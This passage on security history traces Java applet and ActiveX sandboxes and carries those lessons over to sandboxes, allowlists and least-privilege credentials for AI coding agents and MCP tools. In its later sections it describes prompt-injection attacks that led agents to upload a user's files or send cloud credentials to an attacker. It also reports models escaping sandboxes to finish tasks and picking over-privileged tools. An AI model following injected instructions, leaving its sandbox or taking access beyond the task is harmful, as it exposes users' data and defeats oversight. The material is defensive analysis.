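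Three parts of Java enforced the limits:

- The *bytecode verifier* checked an applet before it ran. Applets arrived as bytecode, a compact set of instructions that works on any type of computer. The verifier rejected code that broke Java's rules about types of data, for example by treating a number as a memory address. Without those rules, an applet could have altered the memory of the browser around it.
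- The *class loader* brought in each piece of code and recorded where it came from. It was also meant to stop an applet from replacing one of Java's own components with a version of its own.
- The *Security Manager* decided whether to allow individual operations. Java's library, the large body of trusted code that came with it, had to consult the Security Manager before opening a file or a network connection.

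A serious flaw in any of the three parts of Java's default sandbox could defeat them all. People often described the parts as three layers of defence, which Securing Java's *The Three Parts of the Default Sandbox* calls misleading, because an attacker who got past one did not still have two more to defeat. Securing Java's *Is There Really a Java Security Policy?* explains that the Security Manager relied on the class loaders to distinguish trusted from untrusted code, and also protected the class loaders.

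### How stack inspection worked

To open a file, an applet called a library function, which called others, so the code that finally opened the file was always trusted. If Java had checked only the immediate caller, every request would have passed.

Java therefore looked at the whole chain of calls. A running program keeps a record called the *stack*, with one entry, or *frame*, for each function that has started and not yet finished. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe a simple version of the check, similar to one inside Netscape Navigator 3.0:

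1. Java labels each frame "system" if it belongs to the library and "untrusted" if it belongs to an applet.
2. A system function can set a privilege flag on its own frame to declare that it means to do something dangerous. An applet cannot set the flag, and the flag disappears when the function finishes.
3. Before a dangerous operation, Java searches the frames from newest to oldest.
4. If the search reaches a flagged frame first, Java allows the operation. If it reaches an untrusted frame first, Java refuses.

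Securing Java's *Access Control and Stack Inspection* gives the example of an applet that calls `url.open()`, a library function that fetches web addresses. The browser may already have a copy of the requested item in its cache, a folder on the user's disk. The applet has no permission to read the disk, but giving it a cached copy of a web picture does no harm. The trusted code checks the requested file and sets the flag only if that file is in the cache.

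| Frame, newest first | Applet asks for a cached picture | Applet asks for one of the user's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Library code that opens files | System, no flag, so the search continues | System, no flag, so the search continues |
| `url.open()` | System, flag set, so Java allows the call | System, no flag, so the search continues |
| The applet | Not reached | Untrusted, so Java refuses the call |

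Netscape 4.0, Internet Explorer 4.0 and Java 2 all adopted a more general version. It replaced the single flag with separate privileges for different resources and could give different publishers different permissions. If the search reached the end of the stack without an answer, Netscape refused the call, while Microsoft and Sun allowed it so that existing applications would keep working.

With stack inspection, trusted code could mark when it was using its own authority, which Hardy's compiler could not do. Wallach and Felten translated the method into a formal logic. They proved that it grants access only if the access follows from the local policy and the privileges that functions on the stack have enabled.

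The proof does not show that the functions enable their privileges wisely. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2006) describe a trusted function that enables its own permission to write files and writes to whichever file an applet names. Java would not prevent this, because the stack records who called the function but not who chose the filename. The slides suggest that tracking information flow would help, and FIDES does this for agents.

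For the same reason, stack inspection would not help an MCP host detect prompt injection. When a sentence on a web page leads an agent to send an e-mail, the same functions run in the same order as when the user asks for one.

### How applets escaped

The Princeton researchers found several ways out of the sandbox within months of its release. One defeated the rule that an applet could connect only to its own server. Java enforced this rule with the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses:

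1. Java looked up all the addresses of the server that the applet came from.
2. It looked up all the addresses of the server that the applet wanted to reach.
3. If any address appeared in both lists, it allowed the connection.

An attacker who owned a domain controlled the DNS answers for its names. When the applet asked to connect to one of those names, the attacker's DNS server would return two addresses, one for the attacker's server and one for a mail server inside the victim's company. Java let the applet connect to the second address because the first matched the server the applet came from. The company's firewall did not stop the connection because the applet was running on an employee's computer. The researchers built an applet that did this and then used an old flaw in a mail program to run commands on the mail server.

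In March 1996, David Hopwood at Oxford found another attack, which exploited Java's trust in code on the user's disk. If the name of a code package began with a slash, Java looked for the package at that exact place on the disk. Dean and colleagues realised that an attacker did not need prior access to the disk, because Netscape saved downloaded files in its cache. An applet could have the browser download hostile code as ordinary data and then load it from the cache as trusted code, which could run with all the user's powers. Securing Java records that Netscape fixed the DNS flaw in version 2.01 and Hopwood's in version 2.02.

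The most serious attack began with the verifier, which accepted some bytecode that the Java language prohibited. An applet could use such bytecode to create its own class loader. That class loader could give two pieces of code different definitions of the same type, which let the applet read and change variables that were meant to be private. These included the Security Manager's variables, so the applet could make the Security Manager treat hostile code as trusted.

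Dean and colleagues compared the Security Manager with a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access, is tamperproof and is simple enough to verify. They found weaknesses on all three counts. In particular, programmers working on the library had to remember to call the Security Manager, and Java allowed the operation if they forgot.

Java's library grew enormously after version 1.0, which had eight packages. Oracle, which had bought Sun in 2010, later explained why it was disabling the Security Manager (Oracle, 2024). By then, more than 1,000 library methods needed permission checks and 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. A mistake in any of them might let an applet escape the sandbox.

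Criminals exploited mistakes of this kind in August 2012 and again in January 2013, before Oracle had fixed them. Their applets used trusted library functions that find and call other code to reach restricted parts of Java, and then switched off the Security Manager. The victim only had to visit a web page. On 10 January 2013, the US Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Oracle released a fix a few days later, but the team still advised people to keep Java disabled in their browsers unless they absolutely needed it there.

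The security company Kaspersky attributed half of the exploits it detected in 2012 to Java, and about 90% of those in 2013. These figures count attempts against Kaspersky's customers rather than successful infections. They also reflect how many people were still running old versions of Java, whose flaws were public. Even so, they show that attackers found Java worth targeting despite its sandbox.

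### Signed applets and the return of the prompt

A signed applet could also leave the sandbox with the user's permission, which gave it the same access as a program on the user's own computer. Starting with Java 1.2, Sun tried to make this trust more precise by letting users grant particular permissions to particular code, according to *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java. In an example from McGraw and Felten (1999), an applet with the right signature and web address could use the files in one folder and connect to any computer in one company's domain.

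Few home users would write such a policy. Java's browser plug-in instead showed them a dialog with the publisher's name and asked whether to run the applet. One click gave the applet full access, so an attacker with a certificate didn't need a flaw in the sandbox. A signature showed no more about an applet's safety than about an ActiveX control's.

Dean and colleagues warned in 1996 that people would stop reading HotJava's dialogs and repeatedly click "Okay". They proposed a safer design in which an applet that needed to save a file would open a trusted "File Save" dialog and get access only to the file the user chose. Roesner and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2012, called user-driven access control.

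Oracle changed the rules for applets several times after the attacks began. Java 7 update 10, released in December 2012, added a security slider that controlled how readily unsigned applets could run, and an option to turn Java off in browsers. Update 11 raised the default setting from medium to high, so users had to approve unsigned applets before they ran. In January 2014, update 51 blocked unsigned applets at the high setting and required signed applets to specify whether they needed full access or could stay in the sandbox. Users could still exempt individual web sites.

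This reversed the original purpose of signatures. Unsigned applets were once the ones users could run without much thought, because the sandbox confined them. By 2014, Oracle blocked unsigned applets because the sandbox might fail.

### Why Java abandoned its Security Manager

In 2018, Oracle removed the plug-in that ran applets, but Java programs could still use the Security Manager to limit their own code. Very few did. OpenJDK deprecated it in 2021, and *JEP 486*, by Mullan and Buckley, proposed removing developers' ability to turn it on. Java 24 made that change in March 2025.

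*JEP 411* gives several reasons why developers avoided the Security Manager. A developer who wanted to limit a program to reading files from one directory couldn't restrict reading alone. They also had to list every other permission the program needed, such as writing files or connecting to a server. Stack inspection made this harder because Java checked every function in the chain of calls, so a program normally needed all the permissions of any library it called. The easiest solution was to grant the code every permission, which left it unrestricted.

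Some permissions were also more dangerous than they looked, because code could combine a series of safe operations into an unsafe one. The Cyata attack exploited the same problem in Anthropic's Git and filesystem servers.

Java's Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 flaws on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds of software flaw. OpenJDK recommended isolating the whole Java system from outside, with containers or virtual machines, instead of relying on checks inside the library. It also noted that Microsoft's .NET had stopped supporting a similar system of permissions. Eric Lippert had once described those permissions as an improvement on Internet Explorer's all-or-nothing trust.

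These reasons come from the people who had to maintain the Security Manager, so they naturally emphasize the work it required. But its low adoption is hard to dismiss, since after about 25 years OpenJDK could name only a handful of applications and frameworks that shipped with a Security Manager policy.

### Limits enforced by the operating system

In 2000, the experts at the CERT Coordination Center workshop complained that nothing outside an ActiveX control could restrict its privileges. Internet Explorer 7 added such a restriction on Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. In *Protected Mode*, Windows ran the browser with fewer rights than the user had. An attacker who took over a control could still run code inside the browser, but Windows would block most attempts to change files or settings elsewhere.

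Protected Mode required no work from the control's maker. Windows checked every attempt to write a file, so the protection didn't depend on permission checks in each of a thousand library methods. However, the browser could still read most of the user's files, so Protected Mode was better at stopping an attacker from installing software than at keeping documents secret.

Microsoft's *Internet Explorer's ActiveX Security Mitigations in Use* describes how this worked against a flaw in a video control that let web pages run hostile code. Microsoft blocked the control in July 2009. Until then, Internet Explorer 6 had no protection against the attack. Internet Explorer 7 disabled most controls by default, including this one, and on Vista, Protected Mode helped prevent successful attacks from installing malicious software. Microsoft did not report how many infections either measure prevented.

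A 2011 hacking contest provides some independent evidence that Protected Mode made attacks on Internet Explorer harder but did not always stop them. Stephen Fewer took over Internet Explorer 8 with three separate flaws, one of which he needed just to get out of Protected Mode.

Google's Chrome, released in 2008, went further. It handled web pages in separate processes with almost no access to the user's files, and a small privileged process fetched whatever they needed. Barth, Jackson and colleagues, including members of Google's team, reviewed recent flaws in other browsers that had let attackers run code. About 70% were in the parts that Chrome confined, so its design could have limited the damage from them, but the review did not count attacks that Chrome actually stopped.

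### File and network limits for coding agents

Coding agents run commands that a model has written, and those commands often run other people's code. In October 2025, Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox limits both files and network connections. Without limits on connections, an agent misled by a prompt injection could send the user's login keys to an attacker. If only connections were limited, the agent could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then send the keys.

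When Claude Code runs a command in the sandbox, this happens:

1. Claude Code starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces. Any program the command starts has the same restrictions.
2. The operating system blocks changes to files outside the project folder. Reading is much less restricted, and by default the command can read most of the computer.
3. Network requests go to a proxy, a go-between program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with a list of approved sites.
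4. If the site is not on the list, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. A developer who used to see 200 prompts a day would see 32, and might have enough attention left to read them. The figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent figure comes from a sample of Codex actions, about 93% of which stayed inside the sandbox. The sandbox may have cut approval prompts by less than that, because some of those actions, such as reading a file, might not have needed approval anyway. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Both modes use the same sandbox, so that reduction comes from the reviewing model.

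### What is on by default

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents had different defaults. The table is based on the companies' documentation from the middle of the year.

| Product | Isolation for commands | On by default? | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Operating-system sandbox | Yes | Project folder and temporary folders | Off |
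| Codex in the cloud | OpenAI's containers | Yes | Inside the container | Off after setup |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox | No | Project folder | Approved sites |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Yes | Folders the user shares | Approved sites |

The Claude Code row shows the limits that apply once the user has turned the sandbox on. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start, for example because a required program is missing. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to run the commands instead. In 1996, Dean and colleagues criticised Java for a similar choice, which let an operation go ahead if a check had been forgotten.

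If a sandboxed command fails, Claude may also try to run it again outside the sandbox. This normally requires the user's permission, given with the same kind of click that let a signed applet out of its sandbox. Some ordinary developer tools need this exception because they don't work inside the sandbox, but companies can turn it off. Anthropic has also seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

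According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs inside the project folder cannot change the `.git` folder, where Git keeps its settings, or the folder with Codex's own settings. The Cyata attack depended on writing to a Git settings file. Codex's rule would block that step if the agent used a sandboxed command, but might not if it used an MCP server.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, and MCP servers are its largest gap. Anthropic warns that the agent's file tools, its MCP servers and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run directly on the user's computer. A user who has turned on the sandbox could reasonably assume a local MCP server is inside it. To confine everything, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine, or start the server separately in a sandbox.

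### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own restricted view of a computer's files and processes. A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system. Claude's website runs code in temporary containers on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's own computer.

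Anthropic chose the virtual machine because Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command, so asking them to approve one would achieve little. The virtual machine can access only the folders that users share, and their passwords stay outside it. A shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so a problem starting the machine made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept running commands inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because some needed to work with other programs on the computer and they were harder to audit inside. Anthropic treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install. This is practical, but the access it gives local servers makes them resemble ActiveX controls.

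Strong isolation also hid Cowork's activity from companies' own security software, which could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as monitoring activity live.

OpenAI (2026) combines several of these limits for its own staff. Administrators require Codex to use a sandbox, and employees can't override this. Codex can connect to familiar sites without asking and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. It can't connect at all to Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text, which would make it a convenient place to send stolen data.

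### Leaks through an approved connection

The safety of a list of approved sites depends on everything an agent can do on those sites. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this with a file in the user's shared folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address.

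Anthropic concluded that approving a site means allowing every function the site offers. It now has a proxy in the virtual machine that rejects requests made with anyone else's key. Applets had a similar weakness in 1996. An applet could connect to the server it came from, and if that server also handled mail, the applet could use it to send a message to anyone on the internet.

DNS can still cause problems. Codex blocks site names that lead to private addresses inside the user's network, the type the Princeton researchers reached. But a name can lead to a harmless address when Codex checks it and a private one when the command connects. OpenAI warns that its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises companies that expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level.

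In a test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic e-mailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, and the employee ran it. Among routine steps, the prompt told the agent to read the file with the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Most protections other than a sandbox could not have helped. Because the employee had entered the prompt, a system like FIDES would have labelled the instructions as trusted, and a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes would have found little to flag. A sandbox that kept the agent away from the credentials, or blocked the outside address, would have stopped the theft.

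Someone also has to configure the sandbox correctly. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet.

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the failures came from components it built around that software, such as Cowork's original proxy. This fits the history of Java, where a wide boundary in library code that changed often was much harder to defend than a narrow one in the operating system.

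### Access that the user meant to give

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't protect a mailbox that the user has connected to the agent. Suppose an agent runs in a virtual machine that can reach only the model and the company's mail service. The user asks it to sort the morning's messages, and one of them contains a prompt injection that makes the agent forward last month's contracts to a stranger. The sandbox doesn't block this, because the agent has opened no file outside the virtual machine and has connected only to approved services. The mail service accepts the request because it is valid and comes from an account with permission to send.

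A stricter sandbox would not help unless it cut the agent off from the mail service, and then the agent couldn't do its job. The attack on GitHub's MCP server worked the same way, since all the leaked data travelled between the agent and GitHub. Preventing such attacks requires limits on the account or the tool itself, such as Metere's list of permitted Gmail tools.

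## Narrowing, revoking and removing interfaces

A web page could misuse an ActiveX control only if Internet Explorer loaded it. Microsoft spent years reducing the number of controls that pages could load, and in 2015 it introduced Edge, a browser that did not support ActiveX. A company that connects agents to mailboxes and databases can shrink its interfaces in similar ways by blocking tools, limiting what their credentials cover, or replacing a tool that does almost anything with one that does a single job.

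### Kill bits

A kill bit stops Internet Explorer from loading the control with a particular class identifier. Microsoft (2009) explained in a July security bulletin that the block still works if someone installs the control later, so attackers cannot reuse old signed copies of a flawed control.

Setting a kill bit required no new program code. Microsoft could send a list of identifiers through its update service, which was usually quicker than repairing a control. Other companies could ask Microsoft to block their controls, and Microsoft did this for two controls at IBM's request (Microsoft, 2012). A related setting, the phoenix bit, redirected pages from a blocked control to a replacement.

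Kill bits had no effect in programs that did not check for them. Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008) describes another problem with controls whose flaw is in a separate library file. Microsoft might block the control and release new versions of both the control and the library. If another installer later restores the old library, the new control may use it, bringing back the flaw.

Some dangerous controls also had legitimate uses. In 2008 Microsoft planned to block a control that could leak e-mail addresses, but tests showed that blocking it would partly break Remote Assistance, a Windows feature for getting help from someone at another computer. According to Microsoft's *Safe for scripting*, the company restricted the control to specific applications instead.

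### ActiveX Opt-In and SiteLock

Someone had to find a flaw in a control before Microsoft knew to block it. Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, reversed the default by turning most controls off. Microsoft's *IE7 Security in Brief* explained that Windows included many controls marked as available to web sites, though only some were meant for that use.

Under ActiveX Opt-In, a feature of Internet Explorer 7, the browser warned the user the first time a page tried to load a control, even if the control's maker had labelled it safe for scripting. Microsoft exempted about 60 controls that it knew were meant for web sites, such as Adobe Flash. Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer* gives the example of WinZip, a file compression program that for a time installed a dangerous control. An attacker could exploit that control as soon as an Internet Explorer 6 user visited a hostile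 page, whereas Internet Explorer 7 would have shown a warning first.

Microsoft's list of pre-approved controls soon proved to include a flawed one. In 2006 attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in XMLHTTP 4.0, a control that some corporate applications used to fetch data. Gary Schare, who managed Internet Explorer, argued in The Register's *Attackers end-run around IE security* that web pages could still reach far fewer controls than before. He was right, but that did not help people who had the flawed control. Users still depended on Microsoft's testing for the pre-approved controls, because Opt-In protected them only from controls that were not on the list.

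Some controls, such as a computer maker's update tool, were meant for only one web site. Their developers could add Microsoft's SiteLock code to restrict them to chosen sites. Microsoft recommended it only as an extra defence, because an attacker who inserted a script into a page on a permitted site could still call the control.

Most makers of ActiveX controls did not use SiteLock, so Microsoft added a similar limit to Internet Explorer 8. The browser warned the user the first time a control loaded on a site other than the one that had installed it. The user could allow the control on that site or on every site. Pre-approved controls could run on every site from the start.

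### The 2009 Video control attacks

In July 2009 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Video control, which Windows used for recording and playing television. Chu (2009) warned in *New vulnerability in MPEG2TuneRequest ActiveX Control Object in msvidctl.dll* that a user only had to visit a malicious page to be attacked. Dormann (2009) reported in *Microsoft Video ActiveX control stack buffer overflow* that the same library file contained 45 controls, some of which carried both safety labels. Microsoft found that none of the 45 was meant for Internet Explorer. It offered users a tool for setting the kill bits on 6 July and released them as a general update on 14 July.

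Before a user had the kill bits, protection depended on the version of the browser:

| Version | What stood between a hostile page and the Video control |
|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 6 | Nothing, unless the user had turned ActiveX off |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Opt-In, which kept the control off unless the user allowed it |
| Internet Explorer 8 | Opt-In, separate approval for each site, and by default a memory protection that made hostile code harder to run |

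The comparison matters mainly for Windows XP. Microsoft's bulletin lists Windows Vista as unaffected because Vista restricted the data that pages could pass to this control. The attacks therefore barely tested Protected Mode, which Windows XP did not have.

Opt-In blocked the Video control without anyone having to identify the flaw first. Users of Internet Explorer 6 had to wait for the kill bits, and those who did not install updates remained exposed, so old flaws were still useful to attackers. The Register reported in 2006 that an attack kit costing about $20 had infected 12% to 15% of visitors through a component that Microsoft had fixed that April.

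The Video control's flaw came from a typing error in the Active Template Library, code that many companies used to build controls. CISA's *Microsoft Windows, Internet Explorer, and Active Template Library (ATL) Vulnerabilities* (2009) named Adobe and Cisco among the companies affected. Researchers had also found a way around kill bits, and Microsoft (2009) released an emergency update two weeks after its first update. In Computerwoche's *Microsoft rushes to fix IE kill-bit bypass attack*, Eric Schultze of Shavlik Technologies said that a malicious site could attack him "even though I've applied the patch".

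Kill bits had been bypassed before. In *ActiveX Kill Bit Can Be Bypassed*, Zeltser had linked an earlier bypass to a 2005 patch. But Microsoft's *Overview of the out-of-band release* (2009) reported no known attacks through the library's flaws on people who had installed the July kill bits. Microsoft also promised to block other companies' vulnerable controls when it could not identify the maker.

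### Removing ActiveX and applets

Customers often asked why Microsoft did not release a version of Internet Explorer without ActiveX. In July 2009 Microsoft replied that anyone could turn ActiveX off in a few seconds, but that many sites would then work badly or not at all. A browser maker could not remove ActiveX until websites had another way to do the same things.

HTML5, a later version of the language of web pages, supplied much of what sites had needed plug-ins for, including video and moving graphics. A page can start or pause an HTML5 video but can't use the player to overwrite a file, whereas an ActiveX player ran with all the user's permissions. If a page needs something more sensitive, such as the camera, the browser can give that site access to the camera and nothing else. The browser's maker also maintains the code, so one update fixes a flaw for every site.

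Between 2015 and 2017, Chrome and Firefox dropped the plug-in interface that Java applets relied on, according to the blog post *The feature that made Java famous was already dead*. The programming interface for writing applets lasted much longer. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) records that Java's developers discouraged its use from 2017 and marked it for removal in 2021. With the Security Manager already disabled, they removed the interface in Java 26, released in March 2026 (InfoQ, 2026).

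This last step did little for security, because current browsers had not run applets for years, but it still took a lot of work. Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025) describes a ten-year process in which Oracle's team had to update thousands of tests that used the old interface. Updates to Java 8 still support applets for the few organisations that have a browser able to run them.

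### South Korea's dependence on ActiveX

South Korea found it much harder to give up ActiveX because its banking system had come to depend on it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so the browsers available abroad had only weak encryption. The Korean government developed its own encryption method, SEED, and set up a national system of digital certificates. Browsers did not support the encryption and signing functions this system required, so the banks supplied them through ActiveX.

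Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) reported in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* that Korean banking sites worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. The banks also made customers install antivirus software, a firewall and a program to protect their keystrokes. In the paper's survey, 80 volunteers had used both Korean and foreign online banks, and 70% of them preferred the foreign service, usually because it was simpler or worked better with web standards. When asked about discomfort with Korean banking, 25 people mentioned system crashes after installing the controls.

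In 2014 South Korean President Park Geun-hye ordered officials to abolish ActiveX. Korea Exposé's *Can Moon Jae-in Really Save S Koreans from ActiveX Hell?* reports that she cited the inconvenience to foreigners trying to buy a coat worn by a character in a television drama. The law stopped requiring banks' security programs in 2015, the year Edge launched without ActiveX, but most banks kept demanding the programs.

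The banks' suppliers replaced the controls with ordinary Windows programs. These run all the time and wait for web pages to send them commands over a network connection inside the computer. The Nation's *Can Korea successfully ditch ActiveX once and for all?* warned that such programs kept many of ActiveX's flaws.

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Yun, Jeong and colleagues later examined seven of the new programs and found 19 vulnerabilities. Two programs meant to protect keystrokes could let a hostile web page record what the user typed, including in other applications. Their makers said they could not remove the feature responsible because existing services relied on it, so they restricted which sites could call it. The researchers also cite North Korean attacks in 2023 that exploited programs of this kind and compromised 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers.

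Old copies were common. Researchers checked the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs per person, and 27 people had versions from 2022 or earlier. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties, so they may not be typical. But banks distributed the programs from their own sites, often in old versions, and nobody could update all the copies at once.

South Korea's banks stopped using ActiveX but still let web pages send commands to privileged software on the user's computer, which was the arrangement that had made ActiveX dangerous. The flaw in MCP Inspector depended on the same arrangement. HTML5 was a safer replacement because it did not let pages do everything ActiveX allowed.

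### Allowlists and takedowns for agent tools

An administrator can limit agents to an approved list of MCP servers, much as Opt-In limited pages to approved controls. A proxy between the agent and its servers can also allow or refuse individual tools. Yan built one that applied users' rules before forwarding each call. It used a language model to classify what each tool did, so a rule could fail to apply to a dangerous tool if the model classified it as harmless. No central authority verifies that MCP tools' descriptions are complete, so an administrator who approves a tool from its description alone may repeat the mistake Microsoft made with XMLHTTP 4.0.

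Some evidence suggests that administrators reduce excess permissions. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) examined 1,069 apps for Microsoft 365. Several from the public marketplace requested more than 20 permissions, while those in a working organisation's account tended to request fewer. The organisation's administrators had probably filtered out the apps that requested the most permissions, although the organisation may have needed different kinds of apps.

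Removing a malicious skill from a registry stops new downloads from that registry but does not delete copies already installed. Anyone who had installed one of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported would still have been at risk until they or their agent software deleted it. A remote MCP server can also keep running after a registry removes its entry, and hosts that have saved its address can still connect.

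Kill bits blocked ActiveX controls that were already installed, because Microsoft controlled the browser that loaded them and could update it on most computers. Agents run in hosts from many companies, and each host would have to check a tool against a blocklist before using it. Such a list would work best for flawed tools from honest makers, because a criminal can upload a blocked skill again under another name.

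### Credentials that cover only the task

An approved tool may still have far more access than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarize one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in one repository. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the leak of private code through a planted issue.

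The user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which does require permission to change code. If users had to create a new token for every task, many would probably go back to the broad one. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that gives an agent a small amount of access and lends it more for a limited time:

1. The owner sets the agent's normal access and an outer limit.
2. When the agent requests more, a separate program checks whether this would create a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted content and an outside channel in one session.
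3. If the request is allowed, the extra access uses up part of a budget for as long as the agent keeps it. The agent can see the cost and give back access it no longer needs.
4. The extra access ends when the loan expires or the budget runs out.

The cost rises as a session comes closer to a forbidden combination of properties. If the session already has a fraction φ of the combination, the cost is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). For a combination of three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one and 3 when it has two, and the program refuses any request for the third. An agent that has read private data counts as having that property for the rest of the session, even after it gives up access, because the data is still in its context. This is a sensible answer to a weakness of temporary permissions, but the system is so far only a proposal, and the paper leaves open how well it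 would work in practice.

Online services do not always offer permissions narrow enough for the task. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and found that most requested broad access to read and change data when they needed only a small part of it. A note-taking app, for example, may need to change only certain folders in a user's online storage. The researchers could not see the apps' code and judged what each app needed from descriptions of what it did.

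It can also be unclear which permission is the smallest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365. For 30% to 33% of tasks, two or more minimal sets of permissions would be enough, and each allowed operations that the others did not. Microsoft's privilege scale helps little with the choice, because it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints, or separate functions, and one that reaches 355.

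Narrowing credentials doesn't protect a server that requires none. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 working servers on the internet. About 30% used OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant an app limited access to an account, and 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Many of the rest required no credentials. *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools on open servers that offered to run shell commands for anyone who connected, so an attacker could use them without a prompt injection.

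### Replacing a general tool with a specific one

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries. Its developer could give the agent a tool that runs any command in SQL, the language for working with databases. Alternatively, the tool could accept only an order number and return the details of that order. If a customer's message contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the damage depends on the tool:

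| Tool | What the injected instruction could do |
|---|---|
| Run any SQL, with full access | Read, change or delete anything in the database |
| Run any SQL, with read-only access | Copy every customer's name and address into a reply |
| Look up one order by number | Read other customers' orders one at a time, by guessing their numbers |
| Look up one of this customer's orders | Read orders that the customer is already entitled to see |

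In the last version, the shop's server has to take the customer's identity from the shop's login system. If the model supplied the identity as an argument, an injected instruction could change it. The server could also return only the delivery date and limit the number of lookups. The attacker could still make the agent give a wrong date or write something offensive, which the lookup tool can't prevent.

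An ordinary programming error can also let a narrow tool do more than its developer intended. If the tool pastes the order number directly into a SQL command instead of using a prepared statement, an attacker may be able to supply a whole command in place of the number.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies five places to reduce an agent's access: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the arguments tools accept, the data they return, and what a helper agent receives. The safest order tool reduces access in three of these places by replacing the general tool, restricting the order number and returning less data.

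Specific tools are less flexible than general ones. If the shop's manager asks how many orders arrived late last month, the order tool can't answer, and the developer has to write another one. An attacker can also do more by combining tools as the collection grows. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them when those features are removed.

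### How often agents go beyond what a task needs

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of unnecessary access, and it covers agent skills that do more than the user's task requires. The researchers ran each suspicious skill twice on the same request, the second time without the suspect action. They counted the action as excessive if the skill completed the task without it or if the request had not authorised it. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one excessive action.

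One of these skills was supposed to chart the user's hours of focused work from records on their computer. It also told the agent to collect network settings and command history, and to send the report to an outside Telegram account. Language models made many of the judgements in the study, but the method agreed well with the researchers' own labels on 200 skills. When the researchers rewrote skills so that excessive actions ran only if the task called for them, these actions fell by 89%, and all the tested tasks still worked.

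Agents also choose powerful tools when narrower ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks when a limited one they had not tried would have worked. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Newer models may do better.

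Temporary errors, such as lost connections, made the problem worse, though they gave no reason to think that a more powerful tool would help. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models had a related habit of using a tool that covered many resources at once when they could have called a narrower tool several times.

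Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that this information alone often delayed the switch to a powerful tool but didn't prevent it, especially after an error. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary worked better. A developer who adds an order lookup tool should therefore also disconnect the SQL tool, because otherwise a lost connection may be enough to make the agent use SQL again.
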